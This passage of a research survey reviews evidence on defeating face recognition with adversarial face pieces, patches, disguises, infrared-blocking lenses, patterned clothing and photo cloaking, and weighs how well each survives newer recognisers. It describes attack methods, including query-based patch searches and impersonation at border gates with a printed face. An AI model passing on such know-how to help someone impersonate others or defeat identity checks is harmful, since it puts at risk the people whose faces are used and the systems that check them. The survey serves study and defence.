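Much of that success probably comes from starting the search at the target's own face. In a separate test with ResNet50 as the source, starting from the target's shape and colouring gave 85% success on the commercial service, while starting from the wearer's own gave 42%. The comparison didn't include an unaltered copy of the target's eyes and nose, so it doesn't show how much the computation adds to simply wearing part of someone else's face. A wearer who wants to avoid recognition without impersonating anyone has no such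 obvious starting point.

In the physical tests, the printed pieces raised the average similarity to the target from 22 to 82 on one commercial service's scale and from 24 to 75 on another's. They passed each of four commercial anti-spoofing services in 41 to 48 of 50 cases. On the complete products, which combine recognition with an artefact check, they succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one device and in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 attempts each on the other three.

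These are the strongest physical results in this research against systems the wearer cannot inspect, and the systems are real products rather than laboratory models. But a face piece that gets its wearer accepted as the target about half the time is mainly a threat to systems that unlock phones and doors. AT3D tested only impersonation, and success at that does not guarantee that a search would fail to find the wearer. Each piece was also made for one wearer and one target.

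### A forehead patch built from scores

The 2025 patch needs no gradient. The program starts with a blank rectangle and generates 32 random grey blobs. It tries each blob on photographs of a face, uses ArcFace to measure the similarity to the same person's other photographs, and keeps the blob that lowers the similarity most. It repeats this hundreds of times, occasionally restarting from a blank patch to avoid getting stuck.

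Comparing the patch's designs supports the idea that restricting a pattern helps it transfer, even if the result doesn't look natural. A symmetrical grey patch made FaceNet reject 86% of genuine pairs. Allowing colour reduced that to 58%, and dropping the symmetry reduced it to 69%. Both changes also weakened the patch on ArcFace, so part of the benefit is that a smaller range of patterns is easier to search with a limited number of queries.

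SphereFace, another unseen recogniser, rejected 98.9% of genuine pairs on image files. A plain grey rectangle alone made it reject 29.4%, and a piece of someone else's forehead 58.1%. Like FaceNet, it seems to depend on the forehead more than ArcFace does, so success against these two partly reflects that dependence. The physical trial did not test a plain patch for comparison.

The transfer test was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers changed only the recogniser and kept the same face detector, alignment and 112-by-112 crop. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the patch works on commercial systems or transformers, and they expect human observers to notice it.

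### A contest on image files

A contest at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) measured black-box attacks on a larger scale, though only digitally, with nothing printed or worn. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, describes the contest. The organisers altered photographs using ArcFace as their source model, without inspecting the entrants' recognisers, and the entrants tried to build recognisers that withstood the alterations.

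The table shows how often each kind of alteration succeeded against the top two teams' entries. PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM are both gradient methods. PI-FGSM works in small patches, and SI-FGSM is designed to transfer to other models.

| Alteration and aim | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of black lines, dodging | 71% | 73% |
| Corrupted pixel values, dodging | 82% | 99.95% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 41% | 28% |
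| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14% | 21% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 20% | 14% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6% | 11% |

The two crude alterations, which used no gradient, were far more effective than the computed ones. Someone who doesn't mind being conspicuous may therefore gain more from hiding their face than from wearing a subtle pattern that has to transfer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the crude alterations visibly damaged the whole picture.

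Team-Roma's defence was to blur each image slightly before passing it to FaceNet. Blurring should work less well against worn patterns, which designers make smooth so that cameras can record them.

The recognisers were also weak. On unaltered photographs, with the threshold set so that false matches and false rejections were equally common, the winner had an error rate of 4.1% and the runner-up 12.9%. The best systems in NIST's tests are far more accurate, so these results are better evidence of the attacks' relative strength than of how well a deployed system would resist them.

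In a separate part of the contest, entrants tried to spot altered images. The best detector missed 0.19% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of unaltered images. At that rate, a system watching 100,000 ordinary passers-by would wrongly flag about 3,500 people, assuming one image each.

### What queries give away

An attacker who can see a system's scores has less need to know its parameters, as the searches behind the Face++ glasses and the forehead patch showed. The attacker can use the scores to fit the pattern to that system, and the pattern then has to transfer only if the wearer also expects to meet other systems. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that its digital attack on one black-box recogniser also had some effect on another.

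Operators commonly limit how fast customers can send queries. According to the forehead-patch paper, Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 a minute free of charge and 10 a second by default for paying customers, while Face++ plans start at about three a second. The search for the patch used roughly 10,000 queries, which at those rates would take about eight hours on Azure's free service, 17 minutes on its paid one and an hour on Face++.

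The search may need more queries than reported, because the paper counts one query for each candidate patch but its formula adds up four comparisons per candidate. If a service counted each comparison towards its rate limit, the search times would be about 33 hours, 67 minutes and nearly four hours. Rate limits would therefore slow the search but not prevent it, although an operator could also look for thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

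Withholding the score is more effective. Suppose each good blob lowers the similarity by 0.003. If the service rounds its scores to one decimal place, the program may have to add dozens of blobs before the number changes, and until then it can't tell the good ones from the bad. If the service returns only "match" or "no match", the answer stays the same until the score crosses the threshold.

An attacker can still search using decision-based methods, which start from an image that already fails to match and move it gradually back towards the original, checking each time that it still fails. Tremoço and colleagues note that such attacks can fool face recognisers with very little information, but the attacker learns much less from each query.

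Companies can't hide everything about the recognisers they sell. In the AT3D tests, Yang and colleagues could enrol their chosen targets on the phones and access systems and see whether a printed face got through. A police force can keep its recogniser entirely away from the public, provided that the supplier doesn't offer the same version elsewhere. People could still practise on ArcFace, which is free to download, but they would depend on their results transferring to the police recogniser.

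### Patterns and later recognisers

Neither these four projects nor the earlier trials with makeup, glasses and masks tested a finished accessory on recognisers released after it was made. There is therefore no direct measurement of how quickly a worn pattern loses its effect as new recognisers appear.

Transfer tests are an imperfect substitute. The forehead patch was new in 2025, but FaceNet and SphereFace are both older than ArcFace, the recogniser used to design it. Success on them shows that a pattern can work on older recognisers, but a wearer needs to know whether it will work on newer ones. AT3D's commercial targets were current in 2023, but its pieces were designed and tested at about the same time, so the results don't show whether they work on later recognisers.

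Two earlier trials come closer. The Ben-Gurion makeup, apparently computed on FaceNet, worked against the newer ArcFace, but both models already existed when the team designed the makeup. Cohen and Sharif's existing near-infrared glasses often still worked after they retrained the recogniser, but failed against a different architecture. That trial covered one deliberate change by the same researchers, not several years of product updates.

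The missing test would take little work. Researchers who kept photographs of their volunteers with and without the accessory could run those photographs through each new generation of recognisers without printing anything. They would still need a plain accessory as a control, and they would have to set a threshold for each recogniser.

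## Products and field trials, 2025–2026

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, filmed 39 people in disguises and later ran the same recordings through more recent recognisers. This is close to the missing test of whether accessories keep working as recognisers change. The disguises had no computed patterns, because the researchers wanted to know what people could achieve without any knowledge of the software.

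### Seven disguises from a design workshop

Six professional product designers came up with 120 ideas for wearable ways to avoid recognition in two hours, without discussing what the technology could do. The researchers mocked up 50 concepts and tested them on themselves in spring 2021, using VGG and FaceNet, and 19 worked. According to the paper, all 19 hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks that left both visible failed. Most makeup failed too.

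The team then made seven disguises for volunteers. Three were snoods (fabric tubes pulled up over the face) made from tights and printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The fourth was a pair of dusty safety goggles, suggested by a researcher who couldn't unlock a phone while wearing some. The other three used light: glasses with four bright points along the top of the frame, a straw hat with white LEDs under the brim (the "halo hat"), and a cap that cast moving colours on the face (the "rainbow hat").

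Some earlier mock-ups had worked better. Glasses with eight ultraviolet LEDs defeated the recognisers in different lighting, but they were bulky and had trailing wires, so the team switched to visible light and fewer lamps. Petrelli and colleagues later said that putting the product before the technology had been a mistake, and anyone who wants to sell such an accessory faces the same choice.

### Thirty-nine people at a gate

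In a first trial, 14 white volunteers walked through a hall with a camera high in one corner, along a corridor with a camera above a door frame, and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. At the gate, both recognisers identified every bare face. In the hall, one recogniser correctly identified more than 70% of people only when they wore no accessory or the unlit halo hat, and the other never reached 70%. The team chose the gate for the main trial because its conditions were the most favourable for recognition.

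The main trial took place in July 2023 with 22 white, nine Indian and eight Nigerian participants. Each of them approached the camera 11 times: once with a bare face, once in each snood, once in the goggles, and twice in each lighted disguise, with the light on and off. A laptop recorded the video. The software later examined two frames per second, compared each face with a gallery of one portrait per participant, and named whoever it had recognised in the most frames. Petrelli and colleagues tried 54 settings, combining six recognisers, three face detectors and three ways of measuring distance between embeddings.

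In January 2024 they ran the clips through three more recent recognisers. They also added 3,000 strangers to the gallery and repeated the test with one of these, QMagFace. The table shows the percentage of white participants that each setting identified correctly:

| Worn | Best of 54 older settings | Best newer setting | QMagFace, one setting | The same, with 3,000 strangers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
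| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 71 | 30 |
| Snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 62 | 20 |
| Goggles | 40 | 68 | 50 | 24 |
| Halo hat, lit | 55 | 45 | 32 | 24 |
| Glasses, lit | 59 | 73 | 55 | 57 |
| Rainbow hat, lit | 68 | 76 | 57 | 65 |

The snoods lost most of their effect with the newer recognisers. Their real decline was probably steeper than the table suggests, because the percentages cover only clips in which the software named somebody. In the best older setting, the snood with blobs left six recognised faces in all the white participants' clips, so the 33% represents one or two people at most.

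The first two columns also overstate the recognisers' performance, because Petrelli and colleagues picked the best setting for each disguise after seeing the results, which no operator could do. The difference between the columns reflects a longer period than the year between the two rounds of testing, because FaceNet, one of the older recognisers, dates from 2015, while the newer ones appeared in 2022 and 2023. The newer recognisers came out after the team had invented the disguises but mostly before the volunteers wore them.

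### What the newer recogniser overcame

A statistical model in the paper, which avoids the problem of picking winners, estimates how much each disguise changed the odds of a correct identification compared with a bare face, for one good older setting and for the newer QMagFace. The snood with lines multiplied the odds by 0.05 with the older recogniser and by 0.24 with QMagFace. The figure for the crosses rose from 0.22 to 0.64, while the figure for the goggles hardly changed, from 0.24 to 0.25. The figure for the halo hat's light fell from 0.42 to 0.30, so it did relatively more harm to the newer recogniser.

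This fits the evidence from pandemic masks. Fabric from tights presumably lets part of the face show through, which a better recogniser can use, whereas dusty goggles obscure the eyes and strong light washes out the features. In the model, the lights on the glasses had little effect. With the older recogniser, the glasses multiplied the odds by 0.53 when switched off and 0.47 when switched on, so most of the effect came from wearing glasses at all.

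Adding strangers to the gallery restored much of the disguises' effectiveness. QMagFace's accuracy on white participants fell from 62% to 20% when they wore the snood with lines, but only from 100% to 95% when their faces were bare. A disguise lowers the wearer's similarity to their own portrait, and each extra face is another chance for somebody else to score higher. If each stranger had a one in 1,000 chance of beating the disguised wearer, the wearer would come first 96% of the time with 38 other people in the gallery, but only 5% of the time with 3,038. The older recognisers would probably have become less accurate too, but the team didn't test them on the larger gallery.

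With the larger gallery, the Indian participants' rate in the snood with lines fell only from 78% to 75%. If most of the added faces were white, they would have resembled the white participants more closely. In the goggles, however, the Indian participants' rate fell from 67% to 11%.

### Differences between groups

Petrelli and colleagues conclude that designers should have a particular ethnicity in mind, mainly because of their results with the halo hat. With the older recognisers, the hat's light cut the best accuracy from 100% to 55% for white participants, but only from 89% to 78% for Indian participants and from 88% to 75% for Nigerian participants. They say the light made black faces easier to recognise, but their figures show no improvement in accuracy over a bare face or the unlit hat.

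The groups were also very small. An accuracy of 89% means the software missed one of nine people, and 88% means it missed one of eight. The bare-face results for the three groups therefore differ by one person each.

A disguise can also harm a bystander, who might be stopped in a police search if the wearer is mistaken for him. Across the tests, bare-faced white participants were misidentified 55 times as one Indian man, whose face seems to have been close to many others. Disguised white participants were misidentified as him about 950 times. There were ten disguised walks for every bare-faced one, so if the counts cover the same settings, false matches to him rose from 55 to about 95 for the same number of walks.

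### How the disguises compare with computed patterns

Petrelli and colleagues compare their disguises with computed patterns only by drawing on other researchers' publications. A mask printed with a false nose and mouth failed in their laboratory, but Zolfi and colleagues had succeeded with a similar-looking mask whose pattern was computed. Petrelli's team infers that the computation made the difference. Zolfi's controls support this, because masks printed with ordinary faces concealed far fewer people than the computed one.

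Computed patterns are not necessarily better for the street, because Zolfi's team computed its pattern on the recogniser it faced, while the snoods and goggles needed no such access. Nobody has tested both kinds of accessory on the same people against the same unfamiliar recogniser. Petrelli's team used open-source software to keep the volunteers' faces out of commercial hands. The police system that the National Physical Laboratory tested was far better at a distance than the recognisers in the hall, so the results there are little evidence of how the accessories would perform against a modern street camera.

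### Lenses that block infrared light

Most of the glasses on sale simply block or reflect infrared light, unlike the near-infrared frames that Cohen and Sharif tested. Reflectacles, whose founder has worked on the idea for over a decade, sells infrared-blocking lenses and reflective frames. The online retailer Zenni launched a coating called ID Guard in July 2025 (Help Net Security, *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking*, 2025). The coating reflects near-infrared light and gives the lenses a faint pink sheen. According to Doud (2025), a Zenni director said the company had designed it to make glasses more comfortable outdoors.

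Whether such lenses work depends on the light the camera uses. Apple's Face ID projects more than 30,000 dots of near-infrared light onto the face to build a three-dimensional map. A lens that blocks this light leaves a gap in the map around the eyes. An ordinary camera in daylight records visible light, which passes through a clear lens, so the eyes look much as they would behind any other clear glasses.

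Journalists at 404 Media tested Zenni's ID Guard glasses. *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that Face ID would not unlock an iPhone while the user was wearing the glasses, and that the wearer's eyes were blacked out in infrared photographs. The article also warns that an ordinary daylight photograph would probably still lead to a match in a face database, but it reports no test of this.

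According to CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), IPVM, a publication that examines security equipment, tested infrared-blocking sunglasses on five major video systems, and all five identified the wearer. This result has been widely repeated. The glasses cost about $70 to $100 and did no better than ordinary $25 sunglasses, which served as a control. Most trials of patterned glasses lacked such a control.

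CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has an interest in the result. Its account of Face ID is unreliable, because it first says that Face ID also recognised the wearer and later says that such lenses can disrupt Face ID. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) appears to describe the same test, so the two articles should count as one piece of evidence.

CaraComp also claims that public cameras don't use infrared, which is too sweeping. Many security cameras switch on infrared lamps after dark, and Reflectacles says it designs its glasses for systems that use infrared light. SF Bay View's *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking* reports that the glasses worked on the cameras tried, but the test was informal. A proper trial at night, with a recogniser searching a gallery, would be more informative than a phone failing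 to unlock. A phone requires a strict match with one person and can fall back on a passcode, whereas a surveillance system can accept a weaker match based on the rest of the face.

These lenses should continue to black out the eyes in infrared images, because a software update can't recover light that never reached the sensor. This gives them an advantage over every computed pattern. But a newer recogniser may learn to identify faces without the eyes, much as recognisers learned to identify them without the nose and mouth in 2020. The operator can also add an ordinary camera and a lamp to capture the eyes in visible light.

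### Clothing that hides a person from a detector

Sellers often advertise patterned clothing as protection from facial recognition, although much of it targets a different kind of program, the *person detector*, which draws a box around each human figure in an image. Home security cameras use these detectors to decide when to send an alert. The detector gives each box a confidence score and reports a person if the score is high enough. A suitable pattern on the torso might lower the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so the detector doesn't report the wearer.

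The wearer's face is still visible above the shirt. A face detector usually searches the whole frame, so it can find the face and pass it to the recogniser even if the person detector has missed the body. The clothing can prevent recognition only if the system limits its face search to the boxes drawn by the person detector.

Even against person detectors, published attacks work only some of the time. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites a T-shirt from 2020 that evaded one such detector, YOLOv2, in 57% of cases when people wore it. YOLOv2 belongs to the YOLO (You Only Look Once) family of fast object detectors, which has had many newer versions since.

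A journalist tested several products for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. She set up a popular Imou home camera to alert her phone whenever it detected a human, then walked past it first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented an alert. Reflectacles, which are glasses, did not stop the alerts, as expected, but they did defeat her iPhone's face recognition and a colleague's Windows login.

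She then tried a program that estimates the position of a person's body. The garments that had fooled the camera did not work against this program, even though nobody had adapted it to them.

The review doesn't mention a control walk in an equally loud ordinary shirt, or repeated walks in plain clothes to check that the camera was still sending alerts. It also gives no result of its own for the clothing company Cap_able, whose most expensive garment cost $770. Cap_able tests its products on YOLO, and its founder, Rachele Didero, says the company concentrates on technology that collects biometric data in real time. A test on YOLO shows whether software can find the wearer's body, but not whether a recogniser can identify their face.

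A newer project, noRecognition, belongs in the same category. Its founder, Bill Swearingen, spent a year on it after feeling uneasy about the cameras at a protest he wanted to attend, according to the newsletter article *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*. He has launched a Kickstarter campaign for the clothing and published test results. The article cites a TechCrunch report whose headline says the pattern can stop surveillance cameras from detecting people. This could help a protester if the system only counts or follows bodies, but someone with a photograph of the protester's face could still search for a match.

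### Clothing that shows extra faces

Adam Harvey's HyperFace, a textile pattern from 2017, took the opposite approach to CV Dazzle. It surrounded the wearer's face with shapes that a detector would classify as faces, instead of hiding the real one. Harvey hoped the software would select one of the shapes. He designed the pattern for the detectors of the time, so a modern one may not detect any faces in it.

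Ibsen and colleagues tested 100 T-shirts printed with realistic computer-generated faces. Eight people wore them in front of a white wall in eight recording conditions, which produced 1,608 images. Three modern face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time on average. But when people wore the shirts normally, all three detectors also found the real face every time.

An extra face therefore doesn't stop detectors from finding the real one. A system that compares every face it finds will still identify the wearer, and the extra faces only add processing and possible false matches. A system that keeps only the face with the highest confidence score might pick the wrong one, because the detectors gave both faces about the same score. Covering the real face with the hands reduced its detection to about 8%, but that doesn't require a special shirt.

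Covering the real face matters more for impersonation. Someone at an automated border gate could hide their own face and wear a shirt with the passport holder's face on it, so that the gate compares the shirt with the passport photo. In an earlier study cited by Ibsen and colleagues, two recognisers accepted about 99% of such attempts when the attacker knew which photograph the recognisers would use for the comparison.

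### Detecting a face in the wrong place

Most artefact checks look only at the cropped face, where a good print can be convincing. Ibsen and colleagues instead check whether the face is where a face should be. Their program detects faces and people in the whole picture, takes the top edge of the lowest face and the top edge of the highest person, and computes

$$s \propto y_{\text{face}} - y_{\text{person}}$$

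where $y$ is the distance from the top of the image. For a real face, the two edges are close together. For a face on a shirt, the gap includes the wearer's head and neck.

Suppose the score is the distance from the top of a person's box to the top of their lowest detected face, divided by the image height. In an invented example, the image is 720 pixels high, the person's box starts at 60 pixels and their real face starts at 100, so the score is 40/720, or about 0.06. If they wear a printed face that starts at 400 pixels, the score rises to 340/720, or about 0.47. The best threshold in the experiment was between 0.3 and 0.4. The check works whether or not the wearer hides their real face, because it always uses the lowest face it can find.

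The new check separated all 1,608 attacks from all 152 ordinary images. The best earlier method had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that it missed about one attack in eight when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged the same share of ordinary images. The new check needed no training on T-shirts, so a new printed face would not help an attacker.

Even with a perfect score on 152 ordinary images, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 2%, and the images show only 19 people. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the same images they used to measure success. Their method assumes only one person is in view. In a crowd, a child standing in front of an adult would look like an attack, because the lowest face would be far below the highest head. An operator could fix this by matching each face to its own body, but the researchers didn't test that.

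The check also depends on a person detector, which patterned clothing is designed to fool. If the detector finds nobody, the check returns no score. A border gate could alert an officer whenever that happens. On the street, an operator could use a similar check to discard faces printed on clothing, which would remove even the confusion that HyperFace was supposed to cause.

### Protection or protest

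In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and that people will mistakenly rely on it. He argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software is updated.

The snood results support his argument, since newer recognisers identified most of the wearers, at least in a small gallery. His argument is weaker for lenses that block infrared light and for the goggles, which remained about as effective against newer recognisers, relative to a bare face. Buyers of patterned shirts usually have no independent face recognition tests to go by.

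Designers and sellers make a practical case and a symbolic one for their products. A designer quoted in Schneier's post says his company's patterns confuse algorithms and make people harder to pin down, a modest claim that may be true of some systems. The symbolic case doesn't depend on the software. In the same post, a commentator named Bell agrees that nobody has properly tested these products but calls the clothes "a visible sign of resistance". Mozilla Foundation's review also reports critics' view that anti-surveillance fashion does more to raise awareness than to change anything.

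A garment worn as protest can succeed even if every camera recognises its wearer, provided the wearer knows this. But protest and evasion call for different designs. A protest garment has to stand out. In PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026), an eyewear maker named Troxell promises "a firewall for your face" and says he wants his glasses to blend in.

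Sellers could answer part of Schneier's objection by publishing each test's date, camera, recogniser version and match threshold, and by repeating the test after major updates. Buyers would then know when to stop relying on a product, though they still couldn't remove footage recorded before then.

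## Cloaked photographs and the argument that time favours the recogniser

Schneier warned that a software update can end a garment's protection from that day on. An operator can also run the new software on old images and identify people who went unrecognised at the time. Researchers set out this argument most fully in 2021, for photographs posted online rather than for anything worn.

### Fawkes and LowKey

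Companies such as Clearview AI build their galleries by copying photographs from websites and social media. *Photo cloaking* is meant to spoil those galleries. Before posting a picture, the user runs it through a program that makes faint changes to the pixels. Friends still see the same person, but the recogniser computes an embedding far from the user's usual one. If a street camera later films the user's bare face, nothing stored under their name should match it.

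Patterned glasses do the reverse. They leave the gallery photograph accurate and make the new image misleading.

Researchers at the University of Chicago released the best-known cloaking program, Fawkes, in July 2020. They said it was 100% effective against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). One of them, Ben Zhao, told the university's computer science department that he expected some short-term countermeasures but that such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Clearview's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in cloaking failing, tried cloaked photographs on his company's app that summer and said they did not interfere with it, according to Cape Towner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020).

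Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, presented a stronger program. Apart from a scaling factor, it looks for the altered picture $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\|^2+\|f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $f_1$ to $f_n$ are four recognisers, and $A$ finds, crops and aligns the face. The first distance pushes the altered picture's embedding away from the original's. The second does the same after a slight blur, $G$, so that an operator can't remove the cloak by smoothing the image. LPIPS estimates how different the two pictures look to a person, and $\alpha$ sets how much that difference counts.

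Cherepanova's team tested both programs on photographs of 530 celebrities, cloaking the gallery pictures of 100 of them. For Amazon they also added a million pictures of other people to the gallery. The table shows how often each service found the right person from an unaltered new photograph:

| Gallery pictures | Amazon, first result | Amazon, top 50 results | Microsoft Azure, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
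| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse in tests by Cherepanova and colleagues than its developers had claimed. Cherepanova's team was promoting a rival tool, but it used Fawkes's own code at the strongest setting. The team also points out that Fawkes's developers had tested the commercial services with a gallery of only 50 images.

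Fawkes lowered Amazon's first-result accuracy by 16 percentage points but its top-50 accuracy by only half a point. The cloaks usually pushed the right person a few places down the list, so an investigator who looked through 50 candidates would have found that person almost as often as without cloaking.

### The change in Microsoft Azure

In early 2021 the Fawkes team noticed that Azure had begun to recognise people from pictures that had previously fooled it. Emily Wenger, one of the developers, says in *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* that the service "suddenly somehow became robust" and that the team didn't know why. Microsoft may have changed its algorithm, or the recogniser may have learned from the many cloaked pictures users had uploaded. BGR later reported more definitely that the researchers had found evidence of training against Fawkes.

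The timing is also unclear. Cherepanova's team published its poor Fawkes result for Azure in January 2021. The team may have run its test after the change, or Fawkes may never have worked well on Azure with more than a few dozen pictures in the gallery.

The Fawkes team released version 1.0 in April 2021, and it worked against Azure again. UChicago CS called the episode a "cat-and-mouse arms race", which suggests that each side could keep adapting to the other, but the new version only protected pictures that people had not yet posted. Users had downloaded the original program about half a million times by then, and any picture a company had already copied still carried the old cloak.

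### A trainer who adapts and a trainer who waits

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that there could be no such arms race. They described a game in which, each round, the user posts cloaked pictures and the *trainer*, the company building the recogniser, copies them. The user has to choose a cloak first and can't change it afterwards. The trainer then chooses a method, and can change it in any later round. A cloak therefore has to work against every future recogniser, while each new recogniser only has to work against cloaks that already exist.

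If someone invents a better cloak, the trainer can ignore the new pictures and keep using the old ones. Faces change slowly enough for this to work. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

Radiya-Dixit's team tested two kinds of trainer on the same collection of 530 celebrities. The *adaptive* trainer knows about the cloaking program and uses it to make training material. Fawkes and LowKey were both free to the public, so anyone could cloak as many pictures as they liked. The team cloaked pictures of 265 of the celebrities and trained a recogniser to give the cloaked and original versions the same identity. They then tested the recogniser on other people's cloaked pictures.

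Before this training, the recogniser failed to identify 8% of new photographs of people who hadn't used a cloak and 55 to 77% of those of people who had, depending on the program. Afterwards, the error rate for cloak users was no higher than the average for everyone. The extra training took only 500 steps with 32 pictures each. So little was enough because the cloaks, unlike the patterns in adversarial training, were finished before the training began. It also helped that the team started with a recogniser that the Fawkes developers had already hardened on other pictures.

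The adaptive trainer can also look for cloaked pictures. A small network trained on pictures of 25 people found 99.8% of the cloaked pictures of 20 others, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. But when trained only on pictures cloaked with LowKey, it found only 43.9% of those cloaked with Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police might take an interest in people who are found trying to cloak their pictures.

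The *oblivious* trainer knows nothing about cloaking and installs a better recogniser when one appears. The original Fawkes raised the error rate substantially on only one of the recognisers tested, the one used to compute its cloaks (its source model). Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its own source model and also worked on several older recognisers, but it failed on MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021. Switching to version 1.0 didn't protect people who had already used the original. When half of a person's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one, the error rate on version 1.0's source model fell from 100% to 6%. The recogniser looks for the closest stored picture, so only some of a person's pictures need to be usable.

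LowKey lasted better. It still worked against MagFace and failed only against a recogniser that the team built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in January 2021. This is weaker evidence for simply waiting, because getting CLIP to resist LowKey took some care. The original CLIP identified 83% of unaltered faces and had a 29% error rate on people using LowKey. Training it on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The team then blended the parameters of the two versions:

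$$\theta = 0.6\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}}$$

The blend identified 92% of unaltered faces, and its error rate with LowKey was 16%. A trainer who wasn't concerned with cloaks would probably have kept the more accurate version, which LowKey could still disrupt. So merely updating a recogniser may not overcome a pattern, and an operator has a better chance by deliberately looking for a resistant model.

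### How altered pictures fared on five years of newer networks

Few face recognisers were available for comparison, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used ordinary photographs of objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard test collection. They altered the pictures to fool four networks available in 2015, whose top-five accuracy fell from 93% to zero. Then they gave the same pictures to 14 later networks. The table shows how often six of these named the main object correctly at the first attempt:

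| Network | First proposed | Untouched pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 (WSL) | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ResNeXt-101 (SSL) | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Research on accessories lacks this kind of test, in which one fixed set of altered images is tried against a series of later models. The alterations clearly became less effective over the five years, but progress was uneven, and a network from 2019 did no better than one from 2017. The two ResNeXt networks differ mainly in how their developers trained them, so training can matter as much as the date.

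The paper describes the alterations as nearly ineffective against later models. That is fair for top-five accuracy, which fell only from 97% to 86% on the newest network, but the accuracy of that network's first answer still fell by 26 percentage points. Someone with an altered picture from 2015 would have kept some protection in 2020, though not enough to rely on.

### The argument in premises

Applied to any image with a pattern in it, the argument runs as follows:

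1. The pattern can't change once the camera has recorded it or the user has posted the photograph.
2. The operator keeps the image.
3. The operator later has access to recognisers that differ from the one the pattern fooled.
4. One successful recognition is enough to identify the person.

If all four hold, and each new recogniser has some real chance of success, the operator will probably identify the person in the end.

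The argument's premises are nearly always true for cloaked photographs. Companies copy the pictures to keep them, and users can't get them back. Most people also have old, uncloaked pictures online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture was enough to defeat the tools they tested, and a trainer could restrict the gallery to pictures posted before cloaking existed. They conclude that even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most users.

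In *SoK*, a survey of about 30 methods of resisting face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) later reached a similar view about their own kind of tool. All four had worked on Fawkes, yet they found that no existing method offered lasting protection. They acknowledged that an operator who keeps adapting may always, or eventually, defeat altered gallery pictures.

### What a wearer can change

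Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explicitly leave worn accessories out of their argument. They argue that the evader has the advantage when changing their appearance in front of the camera, because the operator has to install a defence first and the evader can then adapt to it. The 2019 glasses were adapted in this way to a detector for altered faces.

This is true of a live system, where it matters only whether the camera recognises the wearer now. A person whose glasses stop working can buy another pair. Accessories also avoid the problem of old pictures online, because they are designed for the case where the gallery already holds a good photograph of the wearer. Wenger and colleagues count this as an advantage over cloaking.

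Once a camera has recorded the wearer, however, the footage is in much the same position as a cloaked photograph, because glasses designed later cannot change it. Wenger and colleagues therefore describe evasion in front of the camera as one-time protection.

A failed cloak exposes more than a failed accessory, though, because it gives the operator a working gallery picture that can be used to recognise the person in every later photograph. If an accessory in old footage fails, the operator learns only where the wearer was on one occasion. That may be very serious for someone filmed at a banned protest, but it doesn't make their next accessory any less effective.

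Adapting to an accessory may also be harder than adapting to a cloak. The adaptive trainer needed thousands of examples of the cloaking program's output. An operator can buy a pair of mass-produced glasses and photograph volunteers in them, but may never see a second example of a pattern made privately for one person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a similar idea for cloaks, in which each user's cloak would include a secret random element. Existing tools lacked this feature, and they add that it would do nothing against a trainer who waits.

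In the near-infrared and snood trials, changing the recogniser made it easier to identify real people from the same recordings, which is consistent with the argument. The new recogniser doesn't have to be better overall, since the network that recognised people despite the near-infrared glasses was less accurate than the one the glasses had fooled.

### Ten changes of recogniser

Suppose an accessory fools the recogniser on the day, and the operator keeps the footage and changes the recogniser ten times over the following years. If the pattern has a 90% chance of surviving each change, and the changes are independent, its chance of surviving all ten is

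$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

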